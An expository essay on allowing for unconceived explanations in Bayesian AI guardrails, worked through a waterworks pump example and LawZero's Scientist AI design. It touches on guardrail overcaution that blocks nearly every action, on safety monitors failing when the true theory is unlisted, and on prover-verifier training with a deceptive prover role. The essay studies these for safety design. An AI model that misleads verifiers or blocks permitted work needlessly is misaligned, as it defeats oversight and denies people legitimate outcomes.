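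The same gap appears in the pump calculation, where the priors of A, B and C were in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. Suppose the generator leaves out C and the engineer gives the catch-all C's prior of 1. If the pressure record were as likely under the catch-all as under a cracked main (0.30), the catch-all's posterior would be 0.30 ÷ 2.00, or 15%. With a likelihood of 0.03 the posterior would be 1.7%, and with a likelihood of 1 it would be 37%. Even with the prior fixed, the engineer doesn't know whether to leave 2% or 37% for unlisted causes.

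Shimony advised against giving the catch-all any numerical prior. In 1990, the philosopher Wesley Salmon avoided needing the catch-all's likelihood by comparing theories only with each other, since the catch-all term cancels in the ratio of two theories' posteriors.

In 1992 John Earman raised a further problem: each new theory has to take its probability from the catch-all, so later theories get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 15% and every new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.015%, however good it is. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* suggests that finding a new theory may even be a reason to raise the catch-all. This seems right for a theory generator, because an engineer who discovers that it left out a cracked main has learned that it leaves things out.

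### Splitting the catch-all when a new theory arrives

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, developed open-minded Bayesianism, a version of Bayesian reasoning that includes a catch-all without claiming to know its probabilities. In their scheme, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over the possible evidence. A listed theory supplies one distribution or a family of them, and the catch-all contains every distribution that no listed theory supplies. They assign no weights to these distributions, so the catch-all has no single likelihood.

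They write the catch-all's prior as an unknown number τ between 0 and 1, and its likelihood as another unknown, x. The listed theories' priors all shrink by the same factor, 1 − τ. For theory A the posterior is then

(1 − τ) × prior of A × likelihood of A ÷ [(1 − τ) × (sum of prior × likelihood over the list) + τx]

Nobody can work out this number. But the posteriors of A and B have the same denominator and the same factor 1 − τ, so their ratio is still 12 to 5. When someone proposes a new theory, the old τ splits into the new theory's prior and a smaller τ for whatever remains. The theories already on the list keep their ratios to one another.

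Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is clean and a 20% chance if it is unclean. All five tests come back positive. The inspector then thinks of a third possibility, that the test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive. The three theories have equal priors in the table, and every probability in it is conditional on one of the listed theories being true.

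| Theory | Likelihood of five positives | Probability with two theories listed | Probability with three theories listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.0000000001 | 0.00003% | 0.00000001% |
| Unclean kitchen | 0.00032 | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | not listed | 99.97% |

When the inspector thinks of the strips, the probability that the kitchen is unclean falls sharply, even though no new test result has come in. An unclean kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one, as it was before. Before thinking of the strips, an inspector who forgot about the catch-all for unlisted theories would have been almost certain of the wrong theory.

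The inspector's result was a warning, because five infected dishes out of five would be very surprising even in an unclean kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that such surprises usually prompt people to look for new theories. The pressure record from the pump provides no such warning, because a cold sensor makes it exactly as probable as a cracked main does.

The rule about ratios has exceptions too. Romanovskiy builds counterexamples to a closely related rule, and one could also arise at the waterworks. Suppose the engineer realises for the first time that some sensors have heaters. This is relevant to the cold-sensor theory but not to the valve theory, so the odds between them should probably change. The rule works well for a crack in the main, which has no such connection to either theory.

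Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their scheme gives only the probability of each theory if the truth is on the list. They also answer Earman's worry by leaving the size of the reserve indefinite, so that it can't run out. That is reasonable for a scientist comparing theories, but a guardrail has to determine whether a number is above 5%, and it can't do so with the unknown τ in the formula.

Romanovskiy defends their treatment of the catch-all but argues that including one is not always required. That may be right for rational belief, but a guardrail without a catch-all gives the same answers as one that sets τ to zero, and those answers let the pump restart.

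### Numbers for unconceived explanations in physics

In one example from particle physics, researchers did choose numbers. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has a partner whose spin differs by half a unit. Many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the accelerator at CERN, to find these partners, but it hasn't. In *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, Dawid and Wells (2024) calculated how confident different physicists could reasonably have been in a version of the theory with fairly light partners, before and after the LHC failed to find them.

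Part of the evidence is that the strengths of three forces nearly match when physicists extrapolate them to very high energies. Physicists would expect this match if supersymmetry were true along with grand unification, the idea that the three forces are aspects of a single one. Dawid and Wells put the chance of such a match at about one in a thousand if neither idea is true. The match would then favour the combined theory by about 1,000 to 1.

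But something nobody has thought of might also explain the match. Dawid and Wells give this possibility a prior, u, and a likelihood of 1, since by definition it accounts for the evidence. The probability of the match without supersymmetry or grand unification becomes

0.001 × (1 − u) + u

They chose values of u for an optimist, who thinks physicists usually find the promising explanations, for a pessimist, and for a neutral observer in between. The last two columns give their results for supersymmetry after including the other evidence.

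| Observer | u | Factor by which the match favours the combined theory | Confidence in supersymmetry before the LHC | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1.25% | 74 | 82% | 61% |
| Neutral | 2.5% | 38 | 69% | 54% |
| Pessimist | 5% | 20 | 22% | 19% |

Even the optimist's small allowance cuts the evidential weight of the match from 1,000 to 74, and it makes the exact size of a coincidence nearly irrelevant. With u at 1%, a one-in-ten-thousand coincidence and a one-in-ten-million-billion coincidence both end up with a probability of about 1%, because almost all of that probability comes from the unknown explanation. The pessimist also started with less confidence in supersymmetry, so the pessimist's row reflects more than u. The optimist and the neutral observer started with the same confidence, so the difference between their post-LHC figures of 61% and 54% comes entirely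 from their allowances for unknown explanations.

The values of u come from a rough judgement about track records. The neutral observer supposes that about one in 40 theories that look coherent but lack special support turns out to work, and treats an unimagined explanation as about equally likely. Dawid and Wells don't advocate particular values, but they think it is rarely wise to set u below 1% in a field that is still making progress.

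The method avoids the missing likelihood by defining the unlisted theory as an unknown explanation of one particular fact. An engineer could similarly define a hypothesis as "some unlisted fault that would produce exactly these pressure drops". That description fixes the probability of the drops given the fault, but it doesn't determine whether the fault would burst the main.

### The pump with a reserve

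Suppose the engineer gives the catch-all a posterior of 15%. The sensor and the valve share the other 85% in their usual ratio, with an average burst risk of 1.3%. Let h be the chance that a restart bursts the main if the cause is unlisted. The total is

0.85 × 1.3% + 0.15 × h = 0.011 + 0.15h

This total exceeds the guardrail's 5% threshold when h is above 0.26. If h is 0.90, the figure for a cracked main, the total is 14.6%, the same as if the generator had listed C.

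The size of the reserve determines how dangerous unlisted faults would have to be.

| Posterior of the catch-all | Guardrail blocks if h exceeds | Total risk if h is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | 2.3% |
| 5% | 75% | 6.2% |
| 15% | 26% | 16.1% |
| 30% | 14% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 9% | 50.6% |

A person therefore has to supply two numbers with little evidence for either. In the fault-tree studies, people assigned too little probability to "all other problems", and nobody asked them how bad those problems might be. If a person assumes the worst and sets h to 100%, any reserve of 5% or more blocks every restart, including that of a new pump on a new main.

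### A bound that requires the true theory

A guardrail can also be cautious by using the most alarming theory that is still plausible, instead of averaging across theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues studied this approach before LawZero's 2025 design. Their 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explains it with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee adopts its most worried member's estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

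The members' theories aren't equally plausible, so the paper needs a rule for whom to heed. Rank the theories by posterior. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Then use the highest chance of harm among the theories kept. Proposition 4.5 states that if

α < δ × prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm among the kept theories is never below the true one, however much data arrives. The data needn't be independent, which makes the result more realistic than the paper's simpler bound for independent observations.

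With the full list at the waterworks, C's prior is one seventh. For a 95% guarantee, δ is 0.05 and α must be below about 0.7%. Since C has 15% of the total posterior, the guardrail keeps it and blocks the restart.

If the generator never proposes C, the system in effect gives it a prior of zero. No positive α is below zero, so the guarantee no longer holds. The highest risk on the list is then the valve's 2%. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds require the true theory to have a prior above zero.

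More data would not necessarily help. They note that when observations are independent and the true theory is missing, the posterior settles on whichever listed theories best match the true theory's predictions of those observations. A cold sensor might produce nearly the same pressure readings as a cracked main. Another year of readings would then make the system more confident that the sensor was the cause, without making the restart any safer.

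Adding a catch-all to the committee doesn't restore the bound, because the catch-all would need its own posterior and probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues list a more promising idea among their open problems: deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. "The pipe may be too weak for the pressure" is a partial explanation that covers cracks, rust and bad joints. With it, an engineer could list the danger without working out its cause, though someone would still have to recognize that the pipe might fail.

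### Who sets the number

If Stanford is right that scientists usually overlook theories as good as their own, the reserve should be large. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best listed one, the catch-all should be about as probable as that best theory. The best theory's probability can then never exceed about one half. At the waterworks, the sensor and the catch-all would each get 41% and the valve 17%. The guardrail would then block the restart if h were above just 10%.

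An engineer who instead used the physics optimist's 1.25% as the reserve would allow the restart for any value of h. The cathedral paper tentatively argues that a wide range of values is permissible, at least while there is no evidence either way about unconceived theories. Two sensible engineers could therefore agree about everything on the list and still make opposite decisions.

That makes the size of the reserve partly a policy decision, like the safety allowances engineers make for reactors. Whoever is responsible if a main bursts should have a say in the figure and should set it before anyone is deciding on a particular restart, because a manager who loses money every hour the pump is idle will find it easy to believe that a small reserve is enough.

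Past cases can narrow the range. Suppose the generator listed possible causes for 1,000 faults, and engineers later found that 40 of the lists lacked the right one. That record would support a reserve of about 4%. If ten of those 40 faults led to a burst after a restart, the record would also support an h of about 25%. It would still provide little evidence about omissions that occur only in rare, high-stakes cases.

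### Estimating what has not yet appeared

Statisticians have a way to estimate the probability of something new without a record of past mistakes. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It was meant for problems such as estimating the chance that the next animal a biologist catches will belong to a species not yet in the sample. The Good-Turing estimate is

probability that the next draw is new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of draws

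If a draw's kind appears only once in the sample, that draw would have been a surprise to someone who had seen all the others. No other draw would have been, because its kind appears elsewhere in the sample. The share of draws whose kind appears once therefore estimates how often the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen.

An engineer could apply this to a theory generator by running it 100 times on the pressure record. If the sensor comes up in 66 runs, the valve in 28, and six other faults in one run each, the estimate is 6%. The generator can evidently produce more theories, so the engineer should keep sampling.

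The generator that never samples the cracked main proposes the sensor in about 71 of 100 runs and the valve in about 29. No theory appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0 ÷ 100, or zero. That is the correct probability that the generator's next proposal will be a new theory, but it is 15 percentage points too low as the probability that something else caused the pressure drops. The method estimates only how likely the source of the draws is to produce something new, and the source here is the generator.

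The estimate can also be too high. If the generator words its theory differently each time and nobody merges the versions, each of the 100 sentences appears only once and the estimate is 100%. Even with good merging and an honest generator, an estimate of zero doesn't prove that no theory is missing, because a theory that the generator proposes 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs.

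Real faults are a better source of draws. Suppose the water industry has a record of 200 diagnosed pressure faults, and six causes appear in it exactly once. The chance that the next fault has a cause not in the record is then about 3%, and a generator can't lower that figure by omitting theories. The engineer can use it as a starting point for the catch-all's prior. This estimate assumes that the next fault comes from the same mix as the past ones and that the past diagnoses were correct. It also does not determine h.

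### Whether language models answer "none of the above"

In LawZero's 2026 design, an engineer could ask the Predictor how probable it is that neither the sensor nor the valve is at fault, and so might not have to set the reserve by hand. No Predictor exists to test, but researchers have asked ordinary language models similar questions.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Each model answered the questions in both forms.

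| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Accuracy when "none" was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least. With only 68 questions, the differences between models ranked next to each other could easily be due to chance, but every model got worse.

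Newer models do better but are still unreliable. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, choosing a wrong option 10% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5, 21% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for the small GPT-4.1-nano. Ignorance of the mathematics explains little of this, since GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10% of the time on questions it had answered correctly every time in their original form.

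When Kim and Jung told Gemini 3.0 Flash only about the penalty, it chose a wrong option on 31% of the questions it could reliably solve. When they also told it that the list might contain no valid option, it did so on only 9%. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect. An engineer who wants a model to give the catch-all enough weight should therefore state that the list may be incomplete, rather than rely on the penalty.

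A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and see that it isn't on the list, but no such check is possible at the waterworks. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested decision models that may be a closer comparison. These models take a list of choices and return probabilities that add up to 1, as an estimator does when it divides by the total for the theories it has received. When no choice on the list was correct, two of the three models, Jev and Liquid d1, still answered every time. The choice they ranked highest got an average probability of between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the dataset. An engineer who saw only those probabilities would probably have thought the question was fairly settled.

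Familiarity may make the problem worse, because a cold sensor is a more familiar fault than "something else". *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models preferred well-known names and rarely chose "None of the Above" when it was right. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 3.2% of such questions correctly in one dataset.

A model can also answer "none" correctly by luck. *RealFin* (2026) tested models on finance questions, and several correctly chose "none of the above" but gave reasons that didn't support it. One exception, Fin-R1-7B, looked for the missing information before answering. A model that always answered "none" would get a perfect score on all these questions, and Kim and Jung don't measure how often the helpful instruction makes a model reject a list that contains the answer.

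Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 14 models medical questions with and without the answer choices. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the choices and 50.9% without them. Some of the gap is due to lucky guesses, which are easier from a list of four. Still, models evidently recognise many answers that they wouldn't have produced. An estimator may therefore give too little probability to "something else" until someone lists a cracked main, and then score the cracked main quite accurately.

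### The cost of blocking too often

A fixed reserve adds the same amount of risk to every action, so it can't help the guardrail distinguish a dangerous restart from a safe one. The pump example doesn't show this drawback. Suppose the reserve is 15% and h is 30%. The catch-all alone adds 4.5 percentage points of risk, and the guardrail blocks any restart whose listed theories give an average risk above about 0.6%. The engineer could get the same result by dropping the catch-all and lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.6%. With the same 15% reserve, the guardrail blocks everything if h is above one third.

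Bengio and colleagues saw something similar in their 2024 experiment. A simulated agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns and earned rewards, but a reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the game. The agent didn't know which of 1,024 possible reward rules, or theories, applied. With α close to zero, the cautious guardrail considered many theories and rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The true rule was always among the 1,024, so caution reduced the agent's earnings even though no theory was missing.

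They name overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor might help by demonstrating harmless actions. At the waterworks, the reserve could then be much smaller for restarts like those engineers have safely carried out many times, and larger for unusual pressure records or new equipment. But someone has to judge which cases are familiar, and a cracked main can produce a pressure record that looks routine.

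Blocking can also do harm. A town without water can't fight fires, and an unlisted fault may burst the main even if nobody touches the pump. LawZero's 2026 guardrail accounts for this by comparing acting with not acting. Suppose an unlisted fault has a 30% chance of bursting the main either way, and the listed faults have a 1% chance if the pump stays off. With a 15% reserve, the total chance of a burst is 5.6% with a restart and 5.35% without one. A flat 5% threshold blocks the restart, while a guardrail that trips when acting doubles the odds of harm allows it. To use the comparative guardrail, the engineer needs to estimate how much a restart would add to the danger from unlisted faults, which is no easier than estimating h.

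If a block only leaves the pump off, a cautious reserve soon becomes expensive, and people will look for ways round it. If the block sends someone to inspect the pipe, a false alarm takes an afternoon. Suppose a burst costs 100 times as much as an inspection that would find any dangerous fault. With a 15% reserve, the unlisted faults alone justify the inspection once h is above about 7%.

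## What a readable format cannot express

An estimator can weigh only theories written in its format, so the format can leave out a theory even when the generator searches thoroughly and has no motive to hide anything. The format may have no way to express the theory. The theory may be so much longer than its rivals that a preference for short theories gives it almost no probability. Or the system may write the theory down and score it correctly, but in terms that no reader can follow.

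### Gaps in the language

Narrow formats have obvious gaps. An acyclic causal graph can't show that a valve's position changes the pressure while the pressure also moves the valve. An engineer can get around this by making a separate copy of each variable for every minute, so that the pressure at 9:00 moves the valve at 9:01. But a graph with three variables then needs 180 copies for each hour.

The Scientist AI's language has far fewer gaps, because it includes mathematics and code as well as words. Bengio and colleagues base their claim that it can express every known scientific model on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules. If the thesis is right, the language can state any theory whose predictions a computer could calculate. According to Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal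 Induction* (2011), the computer also needs a source of random numbers to cover quantum mechanics.

Even this language can't express every number. There are more real numbers than finite texts, so a theory might depend on a constant that has no finite description. This hardly matters in practice, because some program can always calculate a number as close to the constant as anyone needs.

The causal models in the 2026 paper pose a more practical difficulty, because their equations determine each variable from its causes. A mass in kilograms and the same mass in pounds don't cause each other, but a model in this format must have an arrow from one to the other. Bengio and colleagues expect to need a formalism that handles such constraints better. Their language can still express any theory an engineer could turn into a program, including the theory that a water main is cracked. It is harder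 to say how much probability such a theory would get.

### How length removes a theory

Each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability. If a theory takes 20 more bits (two and a half letters of plain text) in one language than in another, its prior is 2^20, or about a million, times lower in the first language.

Suppose a pump manufacturer designs the language for the waterworks, with short codes for sensors, valves and motors but none for cracks. Anyone describing a crack then has to spell it out. The table shows how this affects theory C, the cracked main, if the rest of the original example stays the same.

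| Extra bits needed for C | C's prior divided by | Posterior of C | Estimated chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.017% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.000017% | 1.3% |

With 20 extra bits, the estimate is the same as if the generator had never proposed C, even though C is on the list with the correct likelihood. More training wouldn't help, because the training target is the posterior, which includes the length penalty, so 1.3% would count as the right answer. The 2026 safety argument assumes that the prior is neutral between outcomes. A language with short names for harmless faults and long names for dangerous ones would violate that assumption, even if nobody intended it to.

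The penalty is smaller when the missing word is useful elsewhere. The Scientist AI is meant to build one model of the whole world, and Bengio and colleagues argue that a single fact can explain records from many different contexts. Once the model has defined "crack" to explain leaking gas pipes and failed boilers, a theory about this main can use the word without defining it again. The prior penalises the definition only once, even if it helps explain thousands of records. The definition of a new kind of mechanism doesn't help explain any other records, so the prior penalises theories that need one most heavily, and these are also the theories people are least likely to think of.

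Short theories tend to be readable, but some are not. The equation exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), from the search for equations describing the early universe, is very short, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it.

### What the invariance theorem promises

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A result called the invariance theorem limits how much this length depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

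K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

where K_U(x) is the complexity of x in language U. The proof is simple. Anyone with a program in V can run it in U by adding an interpreter, and c is the length of that interpreter. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Lisp and Python as an example: a single constant limits the difference between them for every object. A prior based on U therefore gives each theory at least 2^−c times the probability that a prior based on V would give it.

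The constant doesn't grow with the length of the theory or the amount of data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov's guess that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Kolmogorov concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* was well defined for practical purposes. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a novel that takes millions of bits. But the theory "the main has a crack that widens under load" takes only 344 bits in plain text, and a difference of 200 bits could lower its prior probability by a factor of about 10^60.

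Evidence can overcome such a penalty if the theories predict different things. Suppose fifty waterworks have the same design and the same hidden crack, so each restart provides evidence about the others. With the 20-bit penalty, the guardrail allows the first restart at an estimated risk of 1.3%. Each burst favours the cracked main over the cold sensor by 90 to 1 and over the stuck valve by 45 to 1. The estimate for the next plant is 1.7% after two bursts and 5.2% after three, when the guardrail blocks the restart. The system overcomes a million-to-one penalty very quickly, but only after three towns' mains have burst.

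The formal guarantees have the same limitation. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a system that uses the ideal prior to predict the output of a deterministic program makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the language changes that number only by a constant. However, even one mistake by a guardrail may be unacceptable.

No such guarantee covers systems that choose actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using this kind of prior. They found that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. An agent's actions affect what evidence it sees, so it may never discover its mistake. The Scientist AI's Predictor isn't an agent, but its guardrail also affects what evidence people can collect. If a false theory of danger were very short,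 the guardrail might block every restart, and nobody would find out that the theory was false.

### Choosing a language

It would help if researchers could agree on a language with no odd biases, but Rathmanner and Hutter explain why this is difficult. Someone could build any text, however complicated, into the hardware of a general-purpose machine, and the text's complexity on that machine would be 1. One way to exclude such machines is to require that they have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But researchers haven't agreed on a reference machine, and choosing the most natural one would be circular.

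Stricter definitions don't settle the choice either. Bauwens and colleagues examined requirements that researchers have proposed since 1965 and found that many of them leave the same set of complexity measures to choose from. Averaging over all universal machines, meaning machines that can run any program, doesn't avoid the choice. Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that every such average is equivalent to a prior based on a single machine, so setting the weights in the average amounts to choosing a language.

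*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) identifies a further problem for systems that people can build. Ideal priors based on different languages almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate, because each gives some probability to everything the others consider possible. But no computer can calculate an ideal prior, so a working system must use an approximation, and two approximations may never agree.

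Neth's argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, the construction gives a sequence of 0s and 1s that goes against its predictions. If the predictor assigns 1 a probability below one half, the next digit is 1, and otherwise it is 0. A program can produce this sequence by running the predictor. But the predictor never assigns the correct next digit a probability above one half, so it assigns the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

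Every working predictor therefore rules out at least one theory that a program could state. Another predictor may allow that theory and rule out a different one, and then the same evidence may make their predictions differ more. Although a water main is unlikely to behave like a sequence designed to defeat its forecaster, Neth's argument means that engineers can't assume the choice of language will stop mattering once they have enough data.

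### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Some patterns may have no compact description in any language people use. For these, the 2025 design allows, as a last resort, a theory made of a learned model's numerical settings. Bengio and colleagues expect the prior to keep such theories rare because they are long. Ten million 16-bit settings take up 160 million bits, which a pressure record with a few hundred readings could never justify.

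Other kinds of data could justify a network fairly quickly. Suppose an acoustic sensor on the main takes 1,000 readings a second, and a network that recognises the sound of a crack saves one bit per reading compared with the best theory in words. The savings would offset the network's length in about two days.

Only part of the theory has to become opaque as a result. Bengio and colleagues expect the generator to break theories into many simple mechanisms, only some of which would need a complicated formula. An engineer could then read that a crack makes a burst likely and that a particular network detects cracks from sound, without knowing how the network does it. They argue that such a theory could predict at least as well as one large network and be much easier to interpret. The engineer could also see which part of the theory to test by experiment, for example by running the network on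 recordings of pipes that crews later dug up.

Knowledge may also influence a network's answers without appearing in any theory. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned "eliciting latent knowledge". The 2026 design addresses part of this problem by letting people ask whether something is true, rather than what a person would say about it, and by making the Explainer name the unobserved statements it relies on. This still misses beliefs the system can't put into words. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors.

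A belief that the network can't express can even make the system safer. Suppose the network has learned, but can't express, that a subtle pattern in the pressure record goes with cracked mains. It might correctly estimate the chance of a burst at 14.6% while the Explainer lists only the sensor and the valve. The guardrail would block the restart, and the engineer would see a risk that neither listed theory explains.

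Fornasiere and colleagues' proposal would require the system to make its predictions through the readable causal model. That would make the system easier to audit, but the unstated pattern would no longer affect the estimate, which would fall to 1.3%, and the guardrail would allow the restart. The designers have to decide whether to let the system use knowledge that people cannot read.

### When a sentence means something else

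A clear sentence can still mislead if the system uses it differently from the reader. Somebody reported most of the cracks in the waterworks' records, so the system might learn to use "the main is cracked" to mean "somebody has reported a crack in the main". The two meanings fit most of the records equally well. If the main is cracked but nobody has reported it before the restart, the system gives the sentence a probability near zero, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the main is sound.

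Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement gets its meaning from all the evidence it helps to explain, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. They call this semantic anchoring. A hidden meaning that differs from the ordinary one would make the model longer and fit the related evidence less well. For example, the "reported" meaning can't explain why pressure falls before anyone files a report, or why crews sometimes dig up a main and find a crack nobody knew about.

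This is a good reply when the data include many such cases. When they are rare, there is less reason to prefer the ordinary meaning, and the choice of language matters again. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with the invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and people have observed it, or if it is blue and they haven't. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Neth explains that which theory is simpler depends on which terms are basic in the language.

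Similarly, "cracked" is simpler in a language that starts with the condition of pipes, while "reported cracked" is simpler in one that starts with reports. The 2026 design stores most text as records of what people have said, so confusing the two is a realistic risk. The Explainer must treat the truth of a claim separately from the claim itself, a rule meant to prevent this confusion.

Engineers could check whether the system distinguishes a crack from a report of one. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing pairs of sentences that differ in only one respect, such as "the main is cracked" and "an operator said the main is cracked". Engineers could also ask for the probability that the main is cracked and nobody has reported it. A system that had confused the two meanings would put this probability near zero for every main, even old ones in which crews keep finding unreported cracks.

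If the evidence doesn't settle what a sentence means, the system is supposed to remain uncertain between the possible meanings. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the guardrail more cautious, because a dangerous meaning would still count towards the estimated risk. But the estimate can be too low. Suppose the system gives the ordinary meaning of "cracked" a weight of 20% and the "reported" meaning 80%. If the chance of a real crack is 15% and nobody has reported one, the system gives the sentence a probability of 3%. An engineer who used that figure to calculate the chance of a burst would get 4.0% and allow the restart.

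They also argue that confusions about meaning are dangerous only if many of them favour the same harmful outcome, which they expect to be rare. But this one confusion would lead to underestimates of the danger at every waterworks with a new, unreported crack.

### What readability has cost in experiments

Requiring a system to produce readable work can make it less accurate. The best-known evidence comes from school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a language model only for correct answers and found that its solutions became hard for people to check in limited time.

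They then trained the model (the prover) together with a smaller model (the verifier), which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its deceptive role. Over several rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the deceptive ones.

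The resulting model was less accurate than one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that the readable model was 60% accurate and the other model 80%.

Kim and Lee suspected that accuracy fell because one model had to both solve problems and make its solutions easy to check. They trained one model to solve problems and another to translate its solutions into a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the same answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model they trained similarly to Kirchner and colleagues' prover was right only 22.3% of the time.

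This suggests that readability need not reduce accuracy much, at least in arithmetic. Kim and Lee noticed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They acknowledge that the single model may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

A translator is riskier for theories than for arithmetic. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the reasoning differs. At the waterworks, a network might estimate a 1.3% risk because of a pattern it can't express, and a translator might explain the estimate by saying that the sensor is cold. The number would be right, but the theory might give the wrong forecast once the weather warmed up. Neither experiment tested whether people notice omissions, because every problem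 had a single known answer.

Chess provides evidence about knowledge that people didn't already have. The AI system AlphaZero mastered the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from it that seem to go beyond what human players know. After four top grandmasters saw positions illustrating these concepts, they got better at solving such positions.

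So people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine knowledge. But the grandmasters learned from example positions, which a format limited to sentences and equations would leave out. An engineer might likewise learn to recognise a cracked main from recordings before anyone could describe the sound. The grandmasters were also among the world's best players, and the study can't show whether people could learn concepts that its method failed to extract.

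The loss from requiring readability therefore seems to depend on the domain. It is probably small in established sciences, where people wrote the theories to be read and, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the theories explain much of the data with the help of simulations. In school mathematics, the loss was substantial for models trained to do both jobs, but a separate translator nearly eliminated it. In chess, experts learned some of what a network had discovered, but nobody knows how much they missed.

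Requiring a readable theory probably sacrifices more accuracy for images, sound and other raw measurements, where a learned network may be much more accurate than any theory in words. The loss could also be large in poorly understood fields, such as the study of a new disease, but none of these experiments measured it there.

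## What reviewers can check in practice

Even when a format can express every theory that matters, someone has to review what the generator writes in it. Engineers have done similar work for decades at nuclear and chemical plants, where some list what could go wrong, in diagrams and plain sentences, and others review the lists. Accidents later reveal some of the hazards that both groups missed.

### How a reactor fault tree works

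To build a fault tree, an analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, lists its possible direct causes, then lists the causes of those causes, and continues down to simple failures for which there are data, such as a valve that sticks. An "or" gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above, while an "and" gate means that all of them must occur together.

At the waterworks, the top event could be a burst main after a routine restart. Suppose the main bursts if the pipe is too weak for normal pressure, or if the pressure surges and the relief valve fails to open. If the chance of a surge is 10% and that of a valve failure is 2%, the "and" gate gives 10% × 2%, or 0.2%. Adding a 0.1% chance of a weak pipe brings the total to about 0.3%.

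The multiplication assumes that surges and valve failures are independent. If frost causes both at once in 1% of restarts, that omitted cause adds more risk than everything on the tree. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the 1960s, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion a year (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, didn't believe the figures and blamed the error on common-cause failures.

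Analysts also draw event trees, which start from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branch on whether each safety system works. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Analysts use fault trees to find the probability that each system fails.

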